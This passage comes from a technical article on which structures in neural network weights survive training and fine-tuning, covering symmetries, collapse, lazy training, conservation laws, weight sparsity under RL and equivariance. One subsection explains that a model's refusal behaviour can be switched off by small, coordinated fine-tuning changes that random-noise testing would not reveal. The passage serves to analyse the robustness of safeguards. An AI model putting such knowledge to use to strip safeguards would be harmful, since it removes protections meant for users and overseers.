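Adam also fails to preserve some structures that plain gradient descent preserves. Suppose one row of a low-rank matrix is twice another, and a rotation symmetry protects this ratio. The gradient of the first row is then twice that of the second, so gradient descent keeps the ratio exact. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount regardless of gradient size, so the ratio changes.

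Noise can break these structures only if it affects neurons differently. Random minibatches and wrong labels don't break them, because every neuron gets the same examples and the same error. Adding independent noise to each weight's gradient separates identical neurons and revives dead ones. Dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, also separates identical neurons, since one may be on while the other is off. It cannot revive a dead neuron, because that neuron's gradient is zero whether it is on or off.

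Ziyin demonstrated the effect of noise on a small model that learned ten regression tasks in sequence, starting each task from the weights left by the previous one. The model stored each of its 100 weights as a product of two numbers, uv. This creates a symmetry that keeps u and v at zero once both reach it, because the gradient for each factor is a multiple of the other. The number of parameters with vanishing gradients rose steadily from task to task, so structure from earlier training persisted and reduced the model's capacity to learn. An ordinary linear regression did not have this problem. Adding Gaussian noise with a variance of only 0.0001 to the gradients brought the count down to the ordinary model's level, and so did adding a small fixed random number to every weight.

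### Removing the symmetry

Those fixed random numbers work by removing the symmetry itself. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, describe several ways of doing this with one formula,

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W.

The network computes with W_eff = F + D ⊙ W, where W contains the trainable weights, F and D contain fixed numbers, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. One method freezes a random selection of weights at random values, and another gives every weight a random offset and a slightly different scale. An ordinary sparse mask is the case where F is zero and D contains only zeros and ones. If two neurons have different masks, the same F and D generally cannot represent the network with those neurons swapped.

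A symmetry can disappear from the program but still hold on the data. Suppose neuron A can read only x₁ and neuron B only x₂, but the two inputs are equal in every example. A and B can then swap roles without changing any output on the data. Bürgin and colleagues prove a general version for data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace, where neurons with different masks can often compute the same functions. For example, a neuron that cannot read one pixel may recover that pixel's brightness from correlated pixels.

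Even then, the neurons may need weights of different sizes to compute the same thing. If x₂ is always a tenth of x₁, B needs a weight ten times as large as A's, so weight decay favours solutions in which A does the computation. Bürgin and colleagues use this extra weight to measure how thoroughly a method breaks the symmetry, which makes symmetry breaking a matter of degree. If a designer uses masks to give neurons different functions, the neurons can still exchange those functions while the masks hold, provided that their inputs are correlated and the exchange requires little extra weight.

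### When training moves towards an invariant set

Random starting weights almost never lie exactly on an invariant set, and a trained network may have neurons that are only nearly identical. It therefore matters whether training that starts close to such a set moves toward it or away from it.

Let θ be the displacement from the set in one direction. The gradient is zero at θ = 0 and roughly proportional to θ nearby, so each step multiplies θ by a factor that depends on the minibatch. Suppose half of the minibatches multiply it by 1.6 and the other half by 0.5. The average factor is 1.05, so gradient descent on the full dataset would move away from the set. But one step of each kind multiplies θ by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so in a typical run of SGD, θ shrinks towards zero. At a quarter of the learning rate, the factors are 1.15 and 0.875. Their product is about 1.006, so θ grows.

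In general, as Ziyin explains, θ converges to zero when the average logarithm of the factor's size is negative, assuming that the rest of the network changes slowly. Chen and colleagues derive a similar condition by approximating SGD with a continuous random process. In one dimension, with the invariant set at θ = 0, the set attracts training if

L″(0) + D″(0)/2 > 0,

and it does not if the sum is negative. L is the average loss, so L″(0) is positive if the set lies in a valley and negative if it lies on a ridge. D(θ) is the strength of the gradient noise, which is zero on the set itself and grows with distance from it. It is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The condition comes from the logarithm of θ, which changes at an average rate of −(L″(0) + D″(0)/2). "Attracts" here means that a run that starts close enough will stay close with a probability as near to 1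 as we like.

For example, the loss L(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0, where L″(0) = −1. Training should therefore collapse to zero if D″(0) exceeds 2, even though the loss is higher at zero than anywhere else between the two minima. When Chen and colleagues simulated this, runs with little noise settled around the minima, and the collapse to zero appeared abruptly at the predicted noise level.

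The learning rate therefore matters in fine-tuning. If D″(0) is 3 during the original training, halving the learning rate reduces it to 1.5, and the set begins to repel. Neurons that were close to identical can then separate, though this takes longer the closer they were, and exactly identical neurons still can't separate.

Chen and colleagues also worked out when the dead state attracts the neuron in a single-neuron model trained with random label noise of variance ζ². At learning rate η, this happens if σ′(0)ηζ²/2 is greater than |Σxy|/Σx², the steepness of the best-fitting straight line through the origin. Noise therefore drives the neuron into the dead state when the pattern it could learn is too weak. For networks with many weights, they prove only that a more complicated condition is sufficient.

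They then looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using the GELU activation. They counted two neurons as identical if the distance between their weights was within 10% of the weights' length, and a neuron as vanished if its weights were under 10% of the largest in its layer. After training, many layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly the same incoming weights and similar outgoing weights. The theory requires both similarities, and they are very unlikely to arise by chance in so many dimensions. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons.

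The effect of batch size fits the theory less well. Smaller batches mean more noise and so should cause more collapse, but changing the batch size affected the number of independent neurons in complicated ways. The one-dimensional formula is therefore a poor guide to how much a real network will collapse.

Chen and colleagues argue that collapse can be useful. Their networks' accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but training longer at the high learning rate before lowering it improved final accuracy and left fewer independent neurons. This is consistent with collapse preventing the networks from fitting noise, though the longer training may also help in other ways.

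Ziyin trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and examined which neurons near the output were active together. The neurons formed blocks that responded alike when training used weight decay, but such blocks were rare without it, so gradient noise alone seems to have had little effect in that experiment. Similar responses are weaker evidence than the similar weights that Chen and colleagues found, because neurons with different weights can respond alike on a particular dataset.

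### Neurons can merge but not split

How far apart two neurons can move in one step also depends on the learning rate. If their weights are a distance d apart, Yang and colleagues prove that the distance after a step of gradient descent lies between

(1 − ηK)d and (1 + ηK)d,

where η is the learning rate and K is the largest curvature of the loss. If η is below 1/K, the lower limit is above zero, so different neurons cannot become exactly identical. Above 1/K they can. The upper limit applies at any learning rate, and it is zero when d is zero, so identical neurons never split.

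Suppose K = 50, so the threshold for the learning rate η is 0.02. If the loss has a curvature of 50 in the direction of the difference between two neurons, a step with η = 0.02 removes the difference. Yang and colleagues describe the result in terms of topology, the study of shapes that can stretch and bend. Training below the threshold can stretch the cloud of neurons but cannot merge parts of it or tear it, while training above the threshold can also merge parts. Training often reaches regions where the curvature is too high for gradient descent to be stable at the chosen learning rate. The learning rate is above the threshold in those regions, so neurons can merge in ordinary training.

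With K = 50 and η = 0.01, each step can halve the distance between two neurons, so 100 steps could reduce it by a factor of about 10³⁰, which no practical test could distinguish from merging. Each step can also increase the distance by half, so a difference of one millionth could grow to about 1 after 34 steps. Only exact equality is guaranteed to last, so a designer who makes two neurons almost equal cannot rely on them staying that way.

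### Does training protect anything else?

Designers rarely want identical or dead neurons for their own sake. In *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025) investigate which other structures could survive training. They define a structural invariant manifold as a smooth surface in weight space, of any dimension, that gradient flow never leaves, whatever the dataset or loss function. The network's output and the loss must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. This condition allows tanh but excludes ReLU.

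For each input x, one direction in weight space increases the network's output on x fastest. The gradient of any loss on any dataset is a weighted sum of these directions. The data determine which inputs appear in the sum, and the loss determines how much each contributes, but the directions depend only on the architecture and the current weights. The orbit of a point is the set of all points you can reach from it by following the direction for one input, then for another, and so on, forwards or backwards and for any distance. Every point in weight space belongs to exactly one orbit.

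Zhao, Luo and Zhang prove that a surface is a structural invariant manifold exactly when it consists of whole orbits. If it contained only part of an orbit, following the direction for some input would lead out of it, so training with a loss that raises or lowers the output on that input would leave it too. A surface qualifies if gradient flow with squared error never leaves it on any dataset, so other losses don't need to be checked.

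For a linear model with independent features, the whole weight space is a single orbit. The two-weight model is one of these, so it has no smaller set of weights that training preserves on every dataset. A nonlinear model can have such sets. The model a₁exp(w₁x) + a₂exp(w₂x) has exactly three structural invariant manifolds: the whole weight space, the set where the two neurons are identical, and everything outside that set.

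More generally, Zhao, Luo and Zhang prove that every structural invariant manifold of a generic two-layer network comes from a weight-space symmetry. They treat two representative types of activation function, one of which is odd, to limit the number of cases. The relevant symmetries are swapping neurons and, for the odd type, reversing the signs of a neuron's weights.

A key step in the proof also explains why most patterns are vulnerable. If every neuron in a network has a nonzero outgoing weight and at least one nonzero incoming weight, and no two neurons have equal or opposite incoming weights, then the gradient directions for different inputs span the whole weight space. Since we can choose the targets as well as the inputs, we can construct a dataset whose gradient points in any direction, including directly out of the designer's chosen pattern.

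Gradient training can break most designed patterns, depending on the data. A neuron that reads only the left half of an image has zero weights for the right half, but its other weights are not zero, so some dataset will change those zeros. In a convolutional network rewritten as a fully connected one, the neurons that apply the same filter at different positions have their weights in different places, so the symmetry that protects identical neurons does not cover them. That symmetry also does not protect a division into modules that all read the input and contribute to the output.

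For deeper networks, Zhao, Luo and Zhang identify many structures that symmetries protect, but they have not proved that there are no others. One protected structure is a group of neurons, spread over several layers, with zero biases and no connections to the rest of the network. If the activation function passes through the origin, gradient flow never connects the group to the rest of the network or changes the weights inside it. The group remains a separate module, but it receives no input and has no effect on the output.

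The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, where gradient flow preserves some additional quantities. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. Because of this symmetry, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared length of the incoming weights, including the bias, and that of the outgoing weights. This restricts how the neuron can change, but it doesn't keep a chosen weight at zero or two copies of a filter equal.

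A designer could instead add a symmetry deliberately. Ziyin trained a ResNet-18 in which each weight was a product of two numbers, as in the regression model. It reached about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, like an ordinary ResNet-18, but its weights were very sparse. Setting every weight smaller than a millionth to zero made no discernible difference. Once both factors of a weight are exactly zero, plain gradient descent cannot change them. But anyone with access to the weights can replace each pair of factors with their product, which produces an ordinary network where training can make the zero weights nonzero again.

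The theorem shows only that some dataset would change an unprotected pattern. Fine-tuning on a particular dataset may leave the pattern nearly intact, for instance because the data have a matching symmetry or because training barely moves the weights.

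## How much of the initial weights remains after training?

Fine-tuning can leave a pattern nearly intact even when no symmetry protects it, because the weights may not move far. If a network starts exactly on its constraint subspace, its final distance from that subspace can't exceed the distance its weights have moved. For example, if the weights move by 1% of their norm, they end up at most about 1% of their norm away from the subspace. Training can also conserve certain combinations of weights, even when the individual weights change a lot.

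### Learning by moving every weight slightly

Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons and the output

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x),

where the starting weights are random and have a typical size of about 1. Dividing by √m is the standard scaling. The m random terms have different signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is only about √m, and the division brings the output to an ordinary size.

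Training's changes to the weights add up rather than cancel, because the gradient moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If each outgoing weight aᵢ moves by 1/√m, each term changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and all m terms together change it by about 1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight needs to move by only about 0.01, or 1% of its starting size, and with a million neurons by only 0.1%.

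Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what follows for deep networks. Their kernel compares two inputs by multiplying the gradients of the output with respect to the weights:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. In the two-weight model, the gradient is the input, so the kernel for (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0, and training on one doesn't change the output for the other. In most networks, the kernel changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that in an infinitely wide network with the standard scaling, the kernel stays fixed throughout training. The network then learns like a linear model whose features come entirely from the initial weights.

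*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) calls this the lazy regime and shows that it doesn't require a wide network. It depends on how much the output changes when the weights move. Suppose a model with one weight, w, computes f = α(w² − 1), where α is a fixed scale. It starts at w = 1, where the output is 0, and must learn to output 1. If α = 1, the weight has to grow to √2, a change of 41%. If α = 100, it only has to grow to about 1.005.

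For squared error, their test for laziness is whether

κ = |f − y| · |f″| / |f′|²

is much smaller than 1 at the start of training, where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. In the example, κ is 1/(2α), which gives 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.005 for α = 100. When κ is small, the network can remove its error before its gradients have changed much.

In the opposite case, feature learning, the weights move substantially and neurons change what they respond to. Dividing the output by the width m instead of √m, as in the mean-field limit, has this effect. Each weight must then move by about 1 to change the output by 1, however wide the network is.

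Networks seem to need feature learning to learn images well from scratch. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10 both in the usual way and in the lazy regime, which they induced by multiplying the output by ten million. Accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. Part of the gap comes from slow optimisation, since the lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their training data. But older methods that never learn features had reached 82–84%, so there is little reason to think ordinary training of these networks was lazy.

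### Is fine-tuning lazy?

Fine-tuning is more likely to be lazy, because a pre-trained network already has useful features and often starts close to the right answer. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, to learn why fine-tuning a model with 100 million or more weights on a few dozen examples can work without overfitting. When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, as in pre-training, fine-tuning often behaved as the fixed kernel predicts. This fits the formula for κ, since a good prompt makes the initial error |f − y| smaller.

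The result covers small datasets and tasks that suit the model. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), which summarises the later work, describes the kernel behaviour as depending on the prompt and the scale of training. It also mentions a method that penalises the weights to keep the linear approximation accurate, which would be unnecessary if fine-tuning were always lazy. The lazy regime is therefore a reasonable model of brief fine-tuning on a task the network can nearly do already. Long training on unfamiliar data is more likely to move the weights, so a designer can't rely on the lazy regime there.

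### Quantities that gradient flow conserves

Some traces of the starting point survive even when the weights move far. The simplest example is a network with one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity, f = abx. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate −gb and b at the rate −ga, so

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2gab + 2gab = 0.

The data affect only g, which cancels, so if a = 2 and b = 1 at the start, a² − b² remains 3 on any dataset. Therefore a never falls below √3, or about 1.73, and cannot change sign. The network can still learn any multiple of x, because b can pass through zero.

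The conserved number is independent of the function the network computes. The weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give f = 2x, although a² − b² is 3 for the first and −3 for the second. The conserved number does affect how fast the function changes, because ab changes at the rate −g(a² + b²). That rate is −5g at (2, 1) and −4g at the balanced point (√2, √2), where the network also computes 2x.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved the ReLU law given earlier, which has the same form with squared lengths in place of a² and b². If two consecutive layers have no nonlinearity between them, gradient flow conserves a whole matrix,

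W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂,

where W₁ holds the first layer's weights and W₂ the second's. The diagonal entries are the single-neuron laws. The entry for neurons i and j is the dot product of their incoming weights minus the dot product of their outgoing weights, so it records how similar the two neurons are on each side. Networks with masks or shared weights also obey a law, but it covers only the total for each layer, and it counts each shared weight once.

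These laws come from symmetries that can vary continuously, such as rescaling. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, give a general theorem and two further examples:

- A softmax output layer gives the same probabilities if every class score rises by the same amount. For each feature that feeds into this layer, gradient flow therefore conserves the sum of its weights to all the classes.
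- Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's input to a standard spread, so multiplying all the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number changes nothing. Gradient flow conserves the length of those weights.

How much of the starting point such laws preserve altogether depends on how many of them are independent. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) gives a way to count them: subtract the number of dimensions of a point's orbit from the number of weights. The orbit's dimensions include those that open up only by alternating between datasets, much as a driver parks sideways by alternating between forward and reverse.

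A two-layer ReLU network without biases has one conserved quantity per hidden neuron, so the laws of Du and colleagues are the only ones. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights but only 100 conserved quantities. Without the nonlinearity, it would have 5,050. For deeper networks, Marcotte and colleagues found no further laws in numerical checks, but they have not proved that none exist.

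Conservation therefore rules out very little. Fixing 100 combinations of weights leaves training free to move in the other 79,300 dimensions.

### What real training does to them

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so it conserves most of these quantities only approximately. In the model f = abx, a step of size h takes a to a − hgb and b to b − hga. Expanding the squares shows that a² − b² becomes

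(1 − h²g²)(a² − b²).

With a = 2, b = 1, g = 1 and step size h = 0.1, one step changes the weights to 1.9 and 0.8 and reduces a² − b² from 3 to 2.97. The weights change by 5% and 20%, but the difference of their squares changes by only 1%. This decrease is proportional to h², so halving the step size and taking twice as many steps roughly halves the total change in a² − b².

Finite training steps preserve the law for softmax but not the one for batch normalisation. The gradients for the weights from one feature into a softmax layer always add up to zero, so a step of any size leaves the sum of those weights unchanged. For batch normalisation, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so by Pythagoras' theorem each step makes the weight vector slightly longer.

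Weight decay removes the influence of the initial weights more reliably. It adds −λa to the rate at which a changes and −λb to the rate for b, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Under gradient flow, a² − b² then shrinks as e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the step size. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps of size 0.1, it falls from 3 to about 0.41. Kunin and colleagues combined weight decay and finite steps in one formula and compared its predictions with measurements from a VGG-16 network during training on small photographs. The two matched almost perfectly over 100 passes through the data. For the version of the network with batch normalisation, the theory describes 12,751 combinations of weights, which is very few compared with the network's millions of weights.

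The drift is much larger at the edge of stability, where the largest curvature of the loss is about 2/η for learning rate η and the weights oscillate instead of settling. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, studied a model that fits a target y with a product of two weights, ab. Once the weights began to oscillate, a² − b² moved towards zero by an amount comparable to its own size.

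This happens partly because unbalanced solutions have high curvature. Where ab = y, the largest curvature is a² + b², and gradient descent can settle there only if this is at most 2/η. For y = 1 and η = 0.9, a² − b² must therefore end up between about −0.97 and 0.97, so an initial difference of 3 can't survive, though it could at η = 0.5. The drift stops when the oscillations do, which usually leaves some imbalance.

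Developers usually train language models with Adam, whose first step moves a and b equally far. With a step of 0.1, the weights (2, 1) become (1.9, 0.9), which preserves a − b but lowers a² − b² from 3 to 2.8. The conservation laws for gradient flow therefore poorly predict how a language model's weights will change in fine-tuning, so it is better to measure the changes directly.

### How far language models move

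*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of public language models before and after fine-tuning, counting a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for better answers, left between 68.5% and 96% unchanged, although every weight was free to move.

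Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and the changes had almost full rank, so they weren't limited to a few directions. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models did as well as the originals or better, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its counterpart. The close match in weights is less impressive than it sounds, because the learning rate was 0.0000005, so a weight would typically need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far.

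They attribute the sparsity mainly to the data. In RL a model often learns from its own answers, which already have a high probability under the model, so it needs little adjustment. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left most of the weights unchanged (91.2%). A method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers left only about 7% unchanged when the model had not first trained on similar text. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made almost no difference (68.8% against 69.8%).

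The share of weights counted as unchanged depends heavily on the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance from 0.00001 to 0.00000001 reduced that share from 96% to 72% for one model and from 81% to 52% for another.

Rounding can hide changes even from an exact comparison. Most of these models compute with BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is usually lost in rounding. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, so at a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, a change would show up only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

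In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that in models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% kept the same value after rounding. Training programs usually keep a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until some are large enough to alter the rounded value. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that the sparsity disappears when all of training uses 32-bit numbers. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that in a 30-billion-weight model, across five RL set-ups, sparsity was likewise weak in the 32-bit weights and strong after rounding to BF16.

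This is good evidence that RL makes small changes to nearly all the weights and that rounding hides most of these changes. But rounding alone doesn't explain why RL and supervised fine-tuning differ. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test designed for BF16 and still found 36–92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. RL must therefore make smaller changes than supervised fine-tuning, so rounding erases more of them.

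The smaller changes could come from the data, as Mukherjee and colleagues think, or from the lower learning rates that RL needs to stay stable. Miahi and Belilovsky found that the learning rate affected sparsity most, and that using answers up to 32 steps out of date hardly reduced sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues relied partly on public models with different training settings, so the learning rate may account for some of the effect they attribute to the data.

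The dispute matters for designed patterns. If RL left most weights unchanged, most of the zeros in a sparse network would stay exactly zero. If it moves nearly every weight slightly, the pattern survives only approximately. Rounding doesn't protect the zeros, because the smallest change that survives rounding is proportional to the weight's size. A change of 0.000003 to a weight of 0.02 can be rounded away, but the same change turns a weight of zero into 0.000003. Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance would count that weight as unchanged, although it is no longer zero.

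### Small changes that switch a behaviour

Small changes in the weights are much less reassuring if the constraint is a behaviour. Suppose the network with 10,000 hidden neurons refuses a request whenever its output is positive, and the output for some request is 0.5. Fine-tuning can lower it to −0.5 by changing each outgoing weight by about 1%. The weights would be almost the same as before, but the network would no longer refuse the request.

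Testing the network with random noise would not reveal the problem. If each of the 10,000 weights moves by 1% in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the output changes by only about 0.01. Training moves the weights in directions whose effects add up, so changes of the same size have 100 times the effect. A safeguard can therefore withstand a lot of random damage to the weights and still fail after brief fine-tuning.

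Real models can also learn a great deal from small changes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a reasoning model trained by applying RL directly to a base model. After more than 8,000 steps, 86% of its weights were still within 0.00001 of their original values.

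## Does a symmetric network stay symmetric once its weights are freed?

Suppose we train a network in which every layer is equivariant, then free its weights and train it further. The weights can move far without breaking the symmetry, as long as they move symmetrically. In the two-weight model, they did so when the data contained the mirror image of every example. The same result holds for deep networks of any width, but under conditions that real fine-tuning often violates. Even when those conditions hold, the symmetry can be unstable, so that an error too small to notice grows until the symmetry is gone.

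### Symmetric data give symmetric gradients

For a deep network, we first have to define what a transformation does to the weights. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, transforming its weights by g replaces A with gAg⁻¹. This new matrix undoes the transformation on the input, applies A, and transforms the result. The layer is equivariant exactly when gAg⁻¹ = A for every g. In the two-weight model, the transformation swaps the weights, so the equivariant settings are those with w₁ = w₂.

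Transforming a network's weights usually changes the function it computes. Nordenfors and colleagues show that if the original network computes f(x), the transformed network computes g f(g⁻¹x). Transforming the weights therefore has the same effect on the loss as transforming the data in the opposite direction. This assumes that the activation functions are equivariant and that the loss stays the same when we transform the prediction and the target together. Activation functions that act on each pixel separately are equivariant to whole-pixel shifts and quarter turns.

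Now suppose the data contain every transformed copy of each example equally often. Transforming the data then changes nothing, so transforming the weights doesn't change the average loss L:

L(gw) = L(w),

where w stands for all the weights. If g also preserves lengths in weight space, as swaps and rotations do, differentiating both sides gives

∇L(gw) = g∇L(w).

When the weights w are equivariant, gw = w for every g, so ∇L(w) = g∇L(w). The gradient is therefore also equivariant and lies in the constraint subspace. Gradient flow that starts in this subspace stays there, as does gradient descent on the whole augmented dataset. This argument holds for any number of neurons.

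Identical neurons stay identical on any data because swapping them never changes the function. Here the transformation changes the function and preserves only the average loss over symmetric data, so the guarantee depends on the data being symmetric.

### What breaks the argument

Asymmetric data break the symmetry immediately. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that, when the weights are equivariant, augmentation averages the gradient over the group. In the two-weight model, the single example (1, 0) gave the gradient (1, 0), which is the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Averaging over the swap removes the second part. Without augmentation, that part remains and makes the weights unequal. Photographs usually have the sky at the top, so fine-tuning a rotation-invariant network on ordinary photographs can push its weights off the equivariant subspace from the first step.

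Finite samples cause a smaller version of the same problem. Programs usually apply one random transformation to each example instead of all of them. In the two-weight model, if a minibatch contains n examples, each drawn at random from the mirrored pair, the entries of the gradient typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.5/√n, or 0.05 for n = 100. These errors average out over many steps, but each one moves the weights slightly off the subspace. For a small group, a developer can avoid the problem by putting every transformed copy into the same minibatch, which quadruples the computation for quarter turns. This is impossible for rotations in three dimensions, because there are infinitely many.

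The way the network stores its weights can also make the argument fail. A convolutional network still has small shared filters after a designer stops requiring them to be symmetric under quarter turns. For such cases, Nordenfors and colleagues' compatibility condition requires that projecting weights onto the allowed settings and onto the equivariant settings gives the same result in either order. Square and cross-shaped filters satisfy it for quarter turns because turning them doesn't change their shape.

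A filter that can have a nonzero weight in its top-left corner but not in the other three fails the condition. A symmetric filter has four equal corners, so the top-left weight must be zero. The averaged gradient changes all four corners equally, but the network can apply only the change to the top-left one, so one step makes that corner nonzero and breaks the symmetry.

Even with compatible weights, whether training preserves the symmetry depends on the coordinates in which the program stores them. Suppose the program stores c₁ and c₂ and uses the weights w₁ = c₁ and w₂ = 2c₂. The weights (1, 1) then correspond to c = (1, 0.5). On the mirrored pair of examples, the gradient is (0.5, 0.5) for the weights but (0.5, 1) for the stored numbers. A gradient step of size 0.1 takes c to (0.95, 0.4) and the weights to (0.95, 0.8), which are no longer equal. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that gradient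 flow stays in the subspace if the weights are compatible and the map from stored numbers to weights preserves lengths.

### The same stopping points, but not the same stability

Gradient flow stops at stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Under the compatibility condition, Nordenfors and colleagues prove that free training on augmented data and training under the hard constraint have the same stationary points in the equivariant subspace. Therefore, if a developer trains a constrained network until it stops improving, then frees its weights and continues on the same fully augmented data, the gradient is still zero.

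However, the network might be at a saddle point, where the loss is lowest in one direction and highest in another. The hard constraint allows movement only along the subspace, whereas free training also lets the network leave it in directions that lower the loss. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that an equivariant point that is strictly stable under free augmented training is also stable under the constraint, but that the reverse isn't always true.

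In the two-weight version of an example constructed to show the failure, the loss is sinh(w₁)sinh(w₂), which is about w₁w₂ near zero. When the weights are equal, the loss is about w² and has its minimum at zero, but when they are opposite, it is about −w² and has a maximum there. Constrained training, which keeps the weights equal, therefore settles at zero, while free training moves away after the slightest disturbance. The example is artificial because its loss has no lower limit.

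Close to the subspace, the deviation grows or shrinks at a rate set by the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the curvature is −0.5, the deviation after time t is its starting size times e^(0.5t). A deviation of 10⁻⁶ is about 0.001 at time 14, but it reaches about 1.2 at time 28 if the approximation holds that long. Starting a million times closer to the subspace delays this until about time 56. A deviation of exactly zero would stay zero, but rounding errors and random minibatches make that unrealistic. A short fine-tuning run can therefore end with an almost perfectly symmetric network that would have lost its symmetry if training had lasted twice as long.

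### How far freed networks drifted

Nordenfors and colleagues tested this on small convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits. They first trained the networks with invariance to quarter turns strictly enforced, then lifted the constraint and continued training on randomly turned digits. After 50 steps of gradient descent on the whole dataset, the networks that met both conditions on their weights were about 10⁻⁷ from the subspace, much closer than networks that violated either condition. After 50 steps with minibatches of 100, they were about 0.005 away, close to the distance for the other networks.

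Over ten passes through the data, the distance settled at around 0.001 with minibatches of 25 or 100, but grew sharply with minibatches of one. Smaller minibatches are noisier, but the networks trained with minibatches of one also took 100 times as many steps as those with minibatches of 100, at the same learning rate, so noise may not explain the whole difference.

The figure of 10⁻⁷ supports the claim about symmetric gradients but is little evidence about stability. The learning rate was 0.00025, so 50 steps amount to a training time of 0.0125. A deviation growing at rate 0.5 would increase by less than 1% in that time.

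Another experiment compared four symmetry groups, using fully connected networks that started with random equivariant weights. When the networks trained freely on augmented data, their weights left the equivariant subspace in every case, though they stayed closer to it than without augmentation. The weights drifted more slowly when the subspace was smaller. The subspace had about 25% as many dimensions as the full weight space for quarter turns alone, and about 0.13% as many for those turns combined with shifts. Augmenting with a larger group averages the gradient over more transformations, which may explain the pattern, but four groups are too few to establish it.

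### Adding a penalty

A developer who wants to keep the symmetry without a hard constraint can penalise departures from it. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, add the term γ‖Y‖²/2 to the loss, where Y is the part of the weights that lies off the subspace. Under gradient flow on fully augmented data, they show that

d‖Y‖/dt ≤ (c − σ − γ)‖Y‖.

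Here σ is a lower bound on the curvature off the subspace and can be negative, and c is a correction that depends on the starting point. If γ is large enough to make the bracket negative, which is possible for any starting distance, the deviation shrinks exponentially and training converges to the subspace. For a tiny deviation and a curvature of −0.5, setting γ = 0.7 turns growth at rate 0.5 into decay at rate 0.2.

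The proof assumes compatible weights, a nonnegative loss, and uniform bounds on the loss's curvature. Deep networks generally satisfy such bounds only while their weights stay within some range. The proof also requires the augmentation, because with asymmetric data the gradient can point out of the subspace even when Y = 0. In that case, the penalty may only limit how far the weights move.

Nordenfors and Flinth tested four penalty strengths on digit classifiers that started slightly off the subspace. With γ = 100, the networks stayed close to it with or without augmentation. With γ = 1, only those trained with augmentation stayed close, and with γ = 0.0001 even those drifted away. The method works only if whoever fine-tunes the network includes the penalty, so it doesn't help a designer who has published the weights.

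### Leaving one symmetric arrangement for another

Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, found an unstable symmetric solution in an ordinary ReLU network. A "teacher" network with fixed weights labelled random inputs, and a "student" of the same design had to learn to reproduce the labels, so a perfect solution existed. Three of the five inputs were interchangeable. To build this in, the hidden layer had three neurons that changed places along with these inputs, which leaves only two distinct values for the weights between them:

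| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | a | b | b |
| Neuron 2 | b | a | b |
| Neuron 3 | b | b | a |

If a = b, the three neurons are identical, and gradient training can't separate them. With suitably scaled parameters, constrained training therefore can't cross the line a = b. If the teacher has a > b and the student starts with a < b, the student gets stuck at a worse minimum, even though its architecture can represent the perfect solution.

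When Xie and Smidt removed the constraint from a network at such a minimum, the minimum became a saddle. As training continued, the loss fell while the equivariance error rose from zero and then returned to zero. The network had moved from one equivariant subspace to another. Its final weights were the same as the teacher's, except that the hidden neurons were in a different order.

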